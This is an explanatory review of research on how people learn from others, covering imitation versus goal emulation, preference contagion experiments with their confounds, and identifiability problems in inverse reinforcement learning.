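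Chimpanzees seem to switch between copying actions and inferring goals. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. They copied everything the person did when the box was opaque, but when it was transparent they left out the actions that had no effect. Infants also copy selectively, as in the lamp experiment, though the reasons are disputed.

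Copying also depends on other people learning for themselves. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw both raw data and each other's opinions, and imitation improved their performance. But if they had all ignored the data and copied each other, their opinions would have contained little useful information.

### When the copied machine is missing

Charpentier, Iigaya and O’Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, designed a game to separate the two strategies. It has three slot machines and three colours of token. At any moment one colour is worth 10 cents and the others are worth nothing, and the valuable colour changes without warning. Each machine displays its chances of giving each colour, for example:

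| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Right | 5% | 75% | 20% |

On two thirds of the trials, the participant watches a video of another player, who knows which colour is valuable. On the rest, the participant plays for herself. One machine is out of service on every trial.

Suppose the player picks the left machine over the middle one. The left machine gives more green and more blue tokens than the middle one, so he wants one of those colours. He then picks left over right, so the colour he wants must be green. On the participant's turn, the left machine is out of service. Imitation can't guide her choice, because he has rejected each of the remaining machines once and chosen neither. If she emulates, she picks the middle machine, which gives green four times as often as the right one.

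Participants saw the colour of each token the player won but not whether it was worth anything, so they couldn't learn by treating his winnings as their own.

### How the model divides control

In the imitation part of the preregistered model, each machine has a value A that starts at 0. The chosen machine's value moves towards 1, and the rejected machine's value moves towards −1:

A(chosen) becomes A + α × (1 − A)

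A(rejected) becomes A + α × (−1 − A)

With a learning rate of 0.3, the left machine's value rises to 0.3 and then to 0.51, while the values of the other two each fall to −0.3. The softmax rule then gives each of those two machines a 50% chance of being chosen on the participant's turn.

The emulation part uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each colour is the valuable one. The probability of his choice, given a colour, is 1 if he picked the better machine for that colour and 0 if he didn't. The three colours start at 1/3 each. His first choice leaves green and blue at 1/2 each, and his second leaves green at 1. Before each update, the model moves 1% of each colour's probability to the other two, so that a colour whose probability has fallen to 0 can become likely again after a switch.

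A machine's value is then the sum, across colours, of its chance of giving each colour multiplied by the probability that the colour is valuable. The middle machine is worth 0.20 and the right one 0.05. With a β of 10, emulation alone would choose the middle machine 82% of the time.

To decide how much to trust emulation, the model calculates the *entropy* of the machines' values, which is high when they look about equally good:

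H = −sum over machines of value × log₂(value)

R(emulation) = 1 − (H − lowest H) / (highest H − lowest H)

The lowest and highest values of H come from practice trials. In the example, H is 1.58 before the participant has seen anything, 1.41 after the player's first choice and 0.99 after his second. If 1.58 and 0.99 are the practice limits, the reliability of emulation rises from 0 to 0.29 and then to 1. The reliability of imitation depends on how surprising the player's latest choice was. The error for imitation is 1 − A(chosen), and the model rescales this error in the same way, so a larger error means lower reliability.

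The weight on emulation, ω, comes from the difference between the two reliabilities:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(emulation) − R(imitation) + δ)))

P(choice) = ω × P(choice by emulation) + (1 − ω) × P(choice by imitation)

Here δ is a person's general leaning towards emulation. If imitation has a reliability of 0.5 and δ is 0, then ω is 0.62. She then chooses the middle machine with probability 0.62 × 0.82 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.70.

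In half of the blocks, the machines were more alike, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Even if the participant is sure that green is valuable, H is then 1.49, the reliability of emulation is 0.17 and ω is 0.42. She picks the middle machine about 60% of the time. Because each reliability lies between 0 and 1, ω always stays between 0.27 and 0.73 for a person without a general leaning, so neither strategy ever fully controls her choices in the model.

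### Two studies of 30 people

Each participant completed eight blocks of 30 trials in the scanner. The valuable colour changed once in a stable block and five times in a volatile one. The researchers also varied how alike the machines were in both kinds of block. Frequent colour changes make the player's actions less consistent, which should hurt imitation, while similar machines should hurt emulation. After the first study, the researchers preregistered nine models and their analysis of the scans, then repeated the experiment with 30 new people.

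The researchers tested each model by averaging its parameters across 24 participants and using the averages to predict the choices of the other six. The table lists two arbitration models and the best version of each single strategy.

| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Preregistered arbitration | 76.5% | 74.9% |
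| Exploratory arbitration | 76.5% | 76.2% |

The preregistered arbitration model was clearly better than either strategy alone. Its average weight on emulation was 0.60 in volatile blocks with distinct machines and 0.47 in stable blocks with similar machines (0.55 and 0.43 in the second study). These differences are only weak evidence that people adjust their strategy, because the model calculates the weights from quantities the experiment deliberately changed.

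Of the two single strategies, emulation predicted people's choices better in both studies when the machines were distinct. Imitation did better when the machines were similar and the valuable colour was stable. Neither had an advantage when the machines were similar and the colour changed often.

But people could show this pattern without changing the weight. In the example, emulation's preference for the middle machine drops from 82% to 73% when the machines are similar. Emulation then influences the final choice less, so imitation appears to matter more, even for someone who always weights the two strategies equally. None of the nine preregistered models was a fixed mixture of this kind. The studies are therefore good evidence that people combine imitation with emulation, but they leave open whether people adjust the weight given to each.

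The researchers also told participants that the other player knew the valuable colour and always chose correctly. This made emulation unusually easy. If participants had inferred that green was valuable and he then made a choice that didn't fit, they could conclude that the colour had changed. If he had sometimes made mistakes, they would have had to consider that he had made one here. They also didn't have to allow for different tastes, as Collette and colleagues' participants did, because he wanted the valuable token too.

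### The signal for trusting emulation

The published version of the paper, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), reports three areas where activity followed the reliability of emulation: the *ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* (vlPFC, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe), the TPJ, and the rostral cingulate cortex (towards the front of the brain's midline).

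The evidence is strongest for the right vlPFC, where the preregistered analysis gave t-values of 3.50 and 2.62 in the two studies. In the left TPJ, the t-values were 1.72 and 1.96, significant only in a one-sided test. The right TPJ signal did not replicate in that analysis. The cingulate signal for emulation's reliability came from an exploratory search for areas that responded in both studies.

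The size of each update to the participant's beliefs about the tokens correlated with activity in the dmPFC, the pre-SMA and the dorsal striatum, and all three results replicated. Collette and colleagues had found update signals in the pre-SMA and the dorsal striatum.

It is less clear what the reliability signal represents. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that emulation is least reliable in this game when it is hardest to work out which machine is best. The vlPFC might therefore track either how far the participant can trust her inference or how easy the trial feels. Offering larger rewards on some trials could separate these possibilities. If people give up on emulation because it takes effort, they should use it more when the reward is larger, even though it is no more reliable.

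### What the researchers changed afterwards

Brain imaging supported the imitation half of the model less well. In the first study, the reliability of imitation correlated with activity in and around the vmPFC, but this did not replicate. The signal for the difference in reliability between imitation and emulation also came mostly from emulation.

The researchers therefore built a simpler model, the exploratory one in the table. Its imitation part just repeats the player's most recent action among the machines now available, and the reliability of emulation alone sets the weight:

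ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(emulation) + δ)))

People use emulation when it is reliable and otherwise tend to copy. This model predicted choices as well as the preregistered one in the first study and slightly better in the second, with one fewer parameter. In both studies, its imitation signal appeared in the pre-SMA, where activity was higher when the player abandoned his previous choice even though that machine was still available.

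Both one-step copying and the idea that only emulation's reliability matters are exploratory. Charpentier and colleagues arrived at them after seeing the data from all 60 people, so the second study does not confirm them as it does the preregistered results. They say the new model needs a further replication.

Gonzalez and Chang welcome the replication but point out that requiring a signal to appear in two small samples can miss real ones. If each study had a 50% chance of detecting a real signal, only a quarter of real signals would appear in both. The signal for imitation's reliability may have been missed for this reason, and pooling the two samples would have given a better chance of finding it. They also doubt that a model built around such a constrained game will generalise to ordinary life, where people adapt to each other as they interact.

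### Does the balance really change?

Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, did include a fixed mixture, but of a different pair of strategies. Participants played online for orange or blue tokens. On each trial they first watched a partner choose between two boxes and saw which token came out. The partner knew which colour was more likely to earn points but had to learn which box gave that colour, so his choices revealed his goal. Participants then picked a colour and saw how many points it earned. They could learn from the partner's goal or from the points they had earned.

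The dynamic model uses the same weighting formula but replaces the reliabilities of emulation and imitation with those of observation and experience. Each strategy becomes less reliable when its prediction errors are large. Overall, the dynamic model and the fixed mixture predicted choices in blocks left out of the fitting almost equally well, at 59.5% and 59.3% in the first sample and 60.8% and 60.7% in the second. The researchers then asked which model best described each person.

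| Best-fitting model | First sample (126 people) | Second sample (493 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 17% | 5% |
| Observation only | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed mixture | 11% | 32% |
| Dynamic mixture | 21% | 27% |
| No learning | 20% | 17% |

About a quarter of people therefore seem to adjust the balance as they go. But the share of people with a fixed mixture nearly tripled between the samples, so these percentages are a poor guide to how common each strategy is. Participants also chose the better token only 58% and 60% of the time in the two samples, where guessing would get 50%. With choices that noisy, it is hard to be confident which group any one person belongs to.

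There is some evidence for adjustment that doesn't depend on the percentages. When their own choices gave inconsistent results, participants relied less on experience and more on what the partner had done. This shift was larger in the dynamic group than in the fixed group. The dynamic group also learned fastest, as simulations of the model predict.

However, in the dynamic model, the reliability of experience depends partly on the size of the last reward, not just on how accurate the person's prediction was. The researchers added the number of points just won, divided by 100, to this reliability because people relied more on experience after large wins. Suppose someone's prediction was as accurate as it can be, the reliability of observation is 0, and she has no general leaning toward observation or experience. Her weight on observation is 0.29 after a win of 90 points and 0.48 after a win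 of 10, even though her prediction was equally accurate in both cases.

In *Individual differences in autism-like traits are associated with reduced goal emulation*, Wu, Oh and colleagues (2024) used the slot machines again to study the choice between imitation and emulation, with online samples of 943 and 352 people. People with more autism-like traits emulated less but did not imitate less. This suggests that the two strategies are partly separate abilities, although the correlation was only −0.12 in the larger sample, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people. According to Wu's summary, *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), the researchers sorted participants into imitators, emulators, non-learners and a single mixture group. That grouping doesn't show how many people in the mixture group changed their balance between the two strategies.

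The broader case for reliability-based control comes partly from research on how people learn from their own rewards. In *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues argue that the brain runs several systems side by side and gives more control to whichever has been predicting well, with a preference for simpler ones. They cite brain scanning and stimulation studies that point to the anterior prefrontal cortex. An earlier study had linked the right vlPFC to arbitration between habit-like and planned choices, which makes a general mechanism more plausible. For imitation and emulation, though, the link between vlPFC activity and people's choices is so far only correlational.

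### Choosing whom to learn from

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whom to watch. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) had participants watch two partners choose among three options with reward probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Participants then picked one partner to learn from for another 60 trials. In those trials, participants saw the partner's choices and rewards, but not the rewards from their own choices.

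Both partners were simulations that learned at the same rate and differed only in β, which was 20 for the steady partner and 1.5 for the erratic one. Once they knew the true chances, the steady partner would choose the best option 99% of the time and the erratic one 46%. The researchers expected people to prefer the erratic partner, which tries more options but gets worse results itself.

They found the opposite in a preregistered experiment with 55 people. According to their regression, a typical participant would choose the erratic partner only about 27% of the time. In an exploratory analysis that added pilot data, a partner's success best predicted whether participants chose him. His predictability mattered less, and the information his choices provided had no reliable effect. Success and predictability are hard to separate because a higher β increased both.

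People also copied steady partners more than erratic ones. This difference held within individuals, among the 52 participants who had picked each kind of partner at least once. It fits Kang and colleagues' proposal that people learn more from the choices of predictable demonstrators.

Morishita and colleagues also tested a model in which people first learn from the partner's rewards and later switch to copying him. It did no better than a model with a fixed weight. This result counts against a gradual switch over the session, but it doesn't test whether people adjust from one choice to the next according to which strategy has been more reliable.

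## How one's own preferences and one's picture of others' shape each other

People's own preferences and their estimates of others' preferences affect each other, though most models of learning from others keep the two separate. When people know little about someone, they tend to assume that he likes what they like, as Janowski's film buyers and many medical surrogates did. Once they learn what he likes, their own preferences often move closer to his, a shift called *preference contagion*.

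### Starting from one's own taste

In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (2017), Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues asked 31 hungry people to bid for snacks. The participants then learned which snack an earlier participant had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They guessed 30 times for each pair, and after each guess a box marked the correct snack with 80% probability and otherwise the wrong one.

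People made more mistakes on pairs where the partner's taste differed from their own, especially at first. They still made more mistakes on these pairs in the last ten rounds, when they had stopped improving. They also answered faster when their answer matched their own preference.

At least part of the effect doesn't come from people projecting their tastes onto others. Another 30 people did the same task without knowing that the answers were somebody's choices, and they made the same kind of mistakes. People seem to find it easier to learn that an answer is right when it is a snack they like.

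The two groups did differ on their first guess for each pair, before any feedback. Those who knew they were predicting a person did better, apparently because they also considered which snack was more popular. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the more popular snack in each pair, about the average agreement in this experiment. Someone who assumes that a stranger shares her taste will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who always predicts the popular choice will be right 70% of the time.

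In the best-fitting model, a participant's own preferences influence her guesses in two ways. They set her starting belief about which snack is right, and she then updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each round of feedback. They also give the snack she likes a head start in every decision, in a drift diffusion model similar to the one Stuchlý and colleagues used. This head start remains even after feedback has corrected her starting belief.

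Tarantola and colleagues then simulated learners with the participants' actual tastes. Learners with both influences were right 0.69 percentage points more often than neutral ones. The starting belief alone could add 7.2 points on the first guess, but almost nothing once a learner had seen enough feedback. The slight benefit that remained arose because learners who sometimes make mistakes do better when those mistakes favour the snack they like themselves, which other people probably like too. When the simulated partners had random tastes, both influences made learners less accurate. One's own taste is therefore a reasonable first guess for people with common tastes, but will often mislead people with unusual ones.

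Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, found a similar starting point for attitudes to delay, risk and effort. Their 56 participants made choices for themselves, predicted 40 choices of each kind by another person (in fact a computer model), and then chose for themselves again. In the effort task, they had to squeeze a grip to earn money. At first, their predictions were more accurate for someone who shared their attitude than for someone who didn't, but this difference had disappeared by the last five predictions.

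The bias may have faded here, but not with the snacks, because a single number describes how patient somebody is, so every choice helps to correct an observer's estimate of it. The feedback about these two partners was also always accurate. With the snacks, participants had to learn each pair separately, and the feedback was often wrong.

Starting from one's own attitude can also make it hard to learn about people who are very different. When an observer sees a surprising choice, she can conclude that the other person's attitude differs from hers, or that he chooses carelessly (has a low β). In Devaine and Daunizeau's simulations, observers increasingly concluded that the other person was careless as his attitude became more extreme. Their estimates of his attitude moved toward the true value but stopped well short of it.

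### Other people's tastes as evidence about one's own

Someone who switches to a colleague's favourite canteen may just have learned that the food there is good. Learning this changes her beliefs, whereas contagion changes how much she values an outcome she already understands. According to *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, researchers have studied how people's attitudes align with others' in areas including food, risk, effort, delay and moral behaviour.

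Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, propose that this happens because people are unsure of their own tastes. Someone deciding between $10 today and $20 in 50 days may be unsure how much a delay should matter. If so, she can use other people's choices as evidence.

In their model, a person's belief about her own discount rate k is a normal distribution over ln k, with mean m and standard deviation u. For each choice, she draws a value from this distribution and takes the option better at that value. Her choices vary because she is unsure what she wants, whereas under the softmax rule they vary because of noise in choosing. The new model fitted the initial choices of 64% of participants better than the softmax did, though the average improvement was small.

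She also assumes that her own taste and her partner's both come from some group to which they belong, and that each differs from the group's average with a standard deviation of σ_r. The difference between their two tastes then has a variance of 2σ_r². Once she knows his taste well, Bayes' rule gives:

w = u² / (u² + 2σ_r²)

m becomes m + w × (partner's ln k − m)

Suppose her k is 0.01 and her partner's is 0.1, a tenfold gap like the one in the experiment. At first, $20 in 50 days is worth $13.33 to her and $3.33 to him. The table shows how far she moves for different values of u and σ_r.

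| Uncertainty about her own taste (u) | Assumed spread of tastes (σ_r) | Weight on partner (w) | Her new k | What $20 in 50 days is now worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.013 | $12.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.022 | $9.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.046 | $6.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.013 | $12.15 |

When u and σ_r are both 1, which is close to the averages in the experiment, she goes from usually waiting for the $20 to slightly favouring $10 today. The model predicts that people shift more when they are less certain of their own taste, and less when they think tastes in the group vary a lot.

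Moutoussis and colleagues tested this with 738 people aged 14 to 24, who chose for themselves, learned to predict a simulated partner's choices, and then chose for themselves again. The vast majority shifted towards the partner's preferences without going past them. The size of the shift correlated at 0.61 with u and −0.56 with σ_r, each after controlling for the other. Older participants shifted slightly less, apparently because they were more certain of their own preferences.

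These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers estimated u and σ_r from all of a participant's choices, including those she made after learning about her partner, so a large shift would tend to raise the estimate of u and lower the estimate of σ_r. They also acknowledge that they had little independent evidence about σ_r. A better test would estimate u only from choices made before that point and vary how similar the partner seems.

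Devaine and Daunizeau propose a different Bayesian explanation, in which any environment has a best way to weigh delay, risk or effort against reward, and everyone has some private information about it. Another person's attitude is then evidence about that best way, rather than about one's own taste. Their account also links the two directions of influence, because as people align with more people, their own attitudes approach the group's average and become a better starting point for predicting the next person.

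Both explanations concern how people weigh things they already care about, since everyone in these experiments wanted money. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that people also adopt goals from others and come to value outcomes that previously meant nothing to them. Measuring a shift in discount rates does not test that stronger claim.

### Surprise at someone who chooses differently

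The experiment by Moutoussis and colleagues built on an earlier one, reported by Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*. In the first part of the earlier experiment, 27 people made choices about delayed money before and after learning to choose for a partner with a very different discount rate. Their own discount rates shifted towards his, but once they had learned his preferences, their estimates of those preferences showed no detectable bias towards their own.

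Participants' discount rates also shifted when they knew they were choosing for a computer, which makes it less likely that they only wanted to fit in with another person. The result also fits poorly with the idea that people treat a partner's taste as evidence about their own, because a computer's choices should be poor evidence of what a human wants. Garvert and colleagues point out that people often respond to computers much as they do to people, which might explain the result.

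In a control experiment, another group saw the same options as dots on a graph. They had to learn the angle of an invisible line that separated the dots into two categories, which they could do without thinking about anyone's preferences. Their discount rates did not shift detectably. Garvert and colleagues conclude that contagion requires people to work out what the options are worth to someone else. This is plausible, but as with Kang's stimulation results, finding an effect in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ.

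The researchers then scanned 27 other people to test whether contagion involves a change in how the brain represents value. They used *repetition suppression*, the tendency of a brain area to respond less when the same neurons are active twice in a row. If evaluating an offer for a partner weakens the response when a participant next evaluates one for herself, the two evaluations probably share some neurons.

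As the participant learned a new partner's preferences, suppression between herself and that partner increased in the medial prefrontal cortex. It did not increase between her and a second partner whose preferences she had learned before the scan. People with a larger increase also shifted their own discount rates more (r = 0.54). With about 24 people in this analysis, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.8.

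This suggests that learning someone's preferences makes the brain's representations of their values and one's own overlap more. It is less clear that this overlap causes one's own preferences to shift. If a participant's preferences move towards her partner's for some other reason, the value she assigns each offer for herself will be closer to the value she assigns it for her partner, and this alone might increase the overlap.

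The researchers also looked for an error signal that could drive the change. They measured how surprising each of the partner's choices would be, judged by the participant's own preferences. If he takes $10 today when she would have waited with a probability of 0.9, her surprise is 0.9. But if she has learned that he takes such offers with a probability of 0.95, her error in predicting him, the sAPE from the 2012 experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, is only 0.05.

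Activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex tracked how surprising the other person's choice was when measured against the participant's own choice. Garvert and colleagues found no significant activity anywhere for the error measured against the choice the participant had predicted. The first signal might help move the participant's preferences towards the other person's, but it would be a poor way to learn what the other person will do, because it stays large however well the participant can predict them.

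Garvert and colleagues emphasize the striatum, where people with a stronger surprise signal had larger shifts in their own preferences (a correlation of 0.50). However, the striatal signal was far from significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that contagion starts there.

Suzuki and other colleagues found in a 2016 study that people changed their own attitude to risk after learning about another person's, a form of contagion (abstract reprinted in MindBlog, 2016). Someone might gamble more because she expects a higher average payoff or because she minds the uncertainty less. The shift in behaviour accompanied a change in how the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, responded to risk. Signals for expected value did not change, which suggests that participants had changed how they felt about uncertainty.

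### People with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex

If learning someone's preferences depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, people with damage there should find it difficult. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) compared 33 such people, a large sample for this kind of research, with 17 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 healthy people. Participants learned about one person who was more impulsive than they were and another who was more patient, and made their own choices before and after learning about each. The table shows how often they correctly predicted each person's choices, where guessing would give 50%.

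| Group | Impulsive person | Patient person |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 81% | 85% |
| Medial prefrontal damage | 79% | 80% |
| Damage elsewhere | 78% | 80% |

People with medial prefrontal damage did slightly worse than healthy people, but about as well as people with damage elsewhere. So learning a simple preference does not seem to require an intact medial prefrontal cortex, even though this area carries signals about other people's values, including the ones that exchanged roles in Nicolle's experiment. However, the task was deliberately easy and most of the patients probably still had part of the area intact, so the result may not apply to harder problems, such as inferring someone's taste in films.

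The damage had a clearer effect on contagion. People with medial prefrontal damage shifted more towards the impulsive person than healthy people did, but not detectably more towards the patient one. They were also more easily influenced overall than people with damage elsewhere. Earlier brain imaging would suggest the opposite, since dmPFC activity tends to be higher in people who conform more. Su and colleagues suggest that the dmPFC helps people keep their own preferences separate from those they infer for someone else. If so, damage might let the two blend, which fits the growing overlap Garvert and colleagues reported.

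The evidence for the dmPFC in particular is not strong. Among 26 patients, Su and colleagues found one cluster of 282 voxels (small volumes of tissue) where damage was associated with being more influenced by the impulsive person. When they added people with damage elsewhere to the analysis, the cluster shrank to a single voxel in the same place.

The study also challenges the prediction that less certain people shift more. By the measure that Moutoussis and colleagues introduced, people with damage elsewhere were the least certain of their own preferences, yet they were less easily influenced than people with medial prefrontal damage. Even after controlling for uncertainty, people with medial prefrontal damage were more swayed by the impulsive person than healthy people were. This may be because choices can vary for reasons other than uncertain preferences. For example, a brain injury might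 make someone's choices more erratic by affecting her attention, which would give her no reason to trust other people's preferences more.

### The pull of cautious people

People may also be more open to some preferences than to others. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (2026), Pan, Mi and colleagues had 40 people choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Participants also watched and predicted the choices of two other people, a cautious one who gambled about 25% of the time and an adventurous one who gambled about 75%.

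Participants' attitudes to risk shifted towards those of both the cautious and the adventurous person, but the cautious person influenced them more relative to how far apart they had been at the start. The researchers measured these attitudes with α, the exponent in the utility function. Participants who started one unit further from the cautious person shifted 0.45 units more towards him. For the adventurous person, the figure was 0.07, not significantly different from zero. In a preregistered replication with 61 new people, the figures were 0.43 and 0.12.

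This asymmetry depends partly on how one measures it. In the original sample, the raw shifts differed clearly only when the screen described the sure option as losing part of the money rather than keeping part of it. After adjusting for the starting distance, Pan and colleagues found the difference in both versions. Distances in α could be misleading, because the adventurous person's α was much further from neutral than the cautious person's. But they got the same result using the proportion of gambles people accepted, which does not depend on α.

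The researchers also ran the experiment using gambles whose odds were partly hidden, first with 56 people and then with 62 in a replication. Participants again shifted towards the people they watched, but the asymmetry was significantly smaller than for risk, and the researchers could not tell whether there was one. A general tendency to follow cautious people would therefore not explain the results well.

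The asymmetry in risk might arise because participants consider cautious people more like themselves, which would mean a smaller σ_r for cautious people. Participants may also find it harder to imagine being a risk-seeker, as Stuchlý's simulation test suggested. *Deciding When to Align* proposes more generally that people align more with others when they think alignment is more valuable. Any of these might explain why cautious people have more influence, but they don't obviously explain why that influence should weaken when the odds are hidden.

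A similar asymmetry may exist for patience. Moutoussis and colleagues found a slight overall shift towards patience, so Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, analysed the influence of patient and impulsive partners separately. But if people become more patient just from practising the task, this will inflate the apparent influence of a patient partner and hide some of the influence of an impulsive one.

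### Could something else look like contagion?

Researchers estimate a participant's preferences from a limited number of choices, so some people will look more impatient than they are. They will tend to look more average when tested again, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If the researchers paired such a person with a patient partner, her preferences will seem to have moved towards his even if he had no influence on her.

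Regression to the mean is a serious problem for Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment, because partners with a different attitude from the participant's always differed in the direction of the average. Devaine and Daunizeau therefore compared participants who had such partners with participants whose partners shared their attitude. Overall, people changed more after learning about a different partner, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.03). Those who were most reluctant to accept delay, risk or effort at the start changed about as much with a similar partner. In the experiment by Moutoussis and colleagues, the partner's preferences lay in the direction of the expected average two thirds of the time, so regression may have contributed there too.

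Garvert's scanning experiment deals with the problem better, because the two partners' preferences were on opposite sides of the participant's own. Participants shifted towards the first partner and later towards the second. However, the researchers measured the second shift from participants' preferences after the first shift, so a participant who was only drifting back to her usual preferences would also have seemed to move towards the second partner.

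Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring attitudes again before participants watched the second person, and they found no general drift towards neutral attitudes. Errors in measuring people's starting attitudes could still exaggerate how strongly the shift depended on distance. But this would happen with both the cautious and the adventurous person, so such errors do not easily explain why the cautious one had more influence.

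Participants might also keep making the kind of choice they have just made or watched many times. Garvert's control experiment with dots counts against this. Devaine and Daunizeau addressed it by having every simulated person take the lower-cost option exactly half the time. But an impatient person will wait half the time only if the delayed offers are generous. After seeing many generous offers, participants may find ordinary ones disappointing and wait less often, as Stuchlý's participants turned down middling gambles after seeing good ones. This would look like contagion from the impatient person.

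In Pan's experiment, participants saw the cautious and adventurous people choose between the same pairs of options, so a contrast between offers cannot explain why participants' own preferences shifted in different directions. But they saw the adventurous person gamble three times as often as the cautious one, so repetition is harder to rule out. Each experiment excludes the explanation that the other leaves open, so together they are good evidence that at least some of the shift is real contagion. Participants in Pan's replication also kept track of whom they were choosing for. When asked what kind of block they had just finished, they were right more than 99% of the time.

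*Demand effects*, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and go along with it, are harder to rule out. Moutoussis and colleagues told participants that there were no right answers and paid out one of their choices for real, so pretending could cost them money. In Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment, only 19% of participants reported afterwards that they had noticed a change in their attitudes, and those participants had not changed more than the others. This suggests that most people were not deliberately playing along. Garvert's computer partner is less helpful because participants who have guessed the experiment's purpose can go along with a computer as easily as with a person.

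## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Devaine and Daunizeau's simulated observers could attribute a surprising choice to an unusual attitude or to carelessness. Seeing more choices often helps settle such questions, but some stay open however many choices an observer sees. *Identifiability* is whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one explanation. Theorists who study it usually assume that the observer already knows a person's *policy*, which is what she would do, or how often she would do each thing, in every situation.

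### When the person never makes mistakes

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards that would make a given policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because if nothing matters to a person, all her options are equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which her behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but nothing in her behaviour shows that her real reward is the one with the widest margin.

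More interesting rewards can also produce identical behaviour. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described *reward shaping*, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for taking action a in s and ending up in s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a colleague walks through the lobby to a canteen, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One observer thinks she cares only about lunch. Another thinks she also loves arriving in the lobby and hates leaving it, with Φ = 5 for the lobby and 0 elsewhere. Arriving adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her reward. Leaving subtracts 5 one step later, which is 4.5 when discounted back to her arrival, so the two cancel out.

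An assistant could plan her route using either reward, since shaping never changes which actions are best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore ask whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decisions. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for those decisions.

Some ambiguities about a person's values matter only when circumstances change. Suppose the canteen serves soup or curry with equal probability, and she finds out which when she gets there. If soup is worth 6 to her and curry 2, a visit is worth 4 on average. It is also worth 4 if the two values are swapped, so an observer can't tell from her visits which dish she prefers. This doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to send her there today, but if the canteen stops serving soup, a visit is worth 2 in the first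 case and 6 in the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data leave this kind of ambiguity, the inferred reward can be almost anything wherever a new environment changes the consequences of actions. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, which seems reasonable for a choice of lunch.

### When choices are noisy

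In the softmax rule, β only multiplies the value difference, so an observer can infer the product of the two from choices, but not either one separately. All three people in the table choose the better option equally often. The last column shows what would happen if each person's β were 2, for example because they had more time to think.

| Value difference | β | Chooses the better option | Would choose it at β = 2 |
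|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 73% |

This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what the same person will choose in the same conditions. An observer can still recover the relative sizes of her preferences, as long as β is the same for all her choices. But he can't tell how much worse off her mistakes leave her, or whether she or somebody else would benefit more from the last sandwich.

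Noise in people's choices can also help an observer infer their values. Someone who always takes the better option reveals only the order of her preferences. But a softmax chooser picks the worse option more often when two options are close in value, so her error rate shows how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this information depends on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not provide it.

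Delayed consequences add another ambiguity, even if the observer knows β. Suppose β is 1 and a woman goes running on 73% of evenings and watches television on the rest. Running must be worth 1 more to her than television. She may enjoy it that much more, or she may enjoy it 1 less than television but expect to feel fit tomorrow, which is worth 2 to her now.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how large this ambiguity is. For a person who follows the softmax rule and takes the future into account,

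R(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and v(s) is how valuable being in s is to her. Her behaviour reveals π but not v. For any v the observer chooses, the formula gives a reward that would produce exactly her behaviour.

The formula is a rearrangement of the softmax rule, so the proof only has to check that v would be her value function under the reward the formula gives. The largest gap between v and her true values under that reward can be no more than γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, the gap must be zero. Counting leads to the same conclusion. With ten states and three actions there are 30 rewards to find, but the three probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, and the missing ten are the values of v, one for each state.

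### When the planner is unknown

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the woman tends to choose what she values. If β could be negative, a value difference of −1 with a β of −1 would also predict 73%. She would then prefer the option she chooses less often, and most of her choices would be mistakes.

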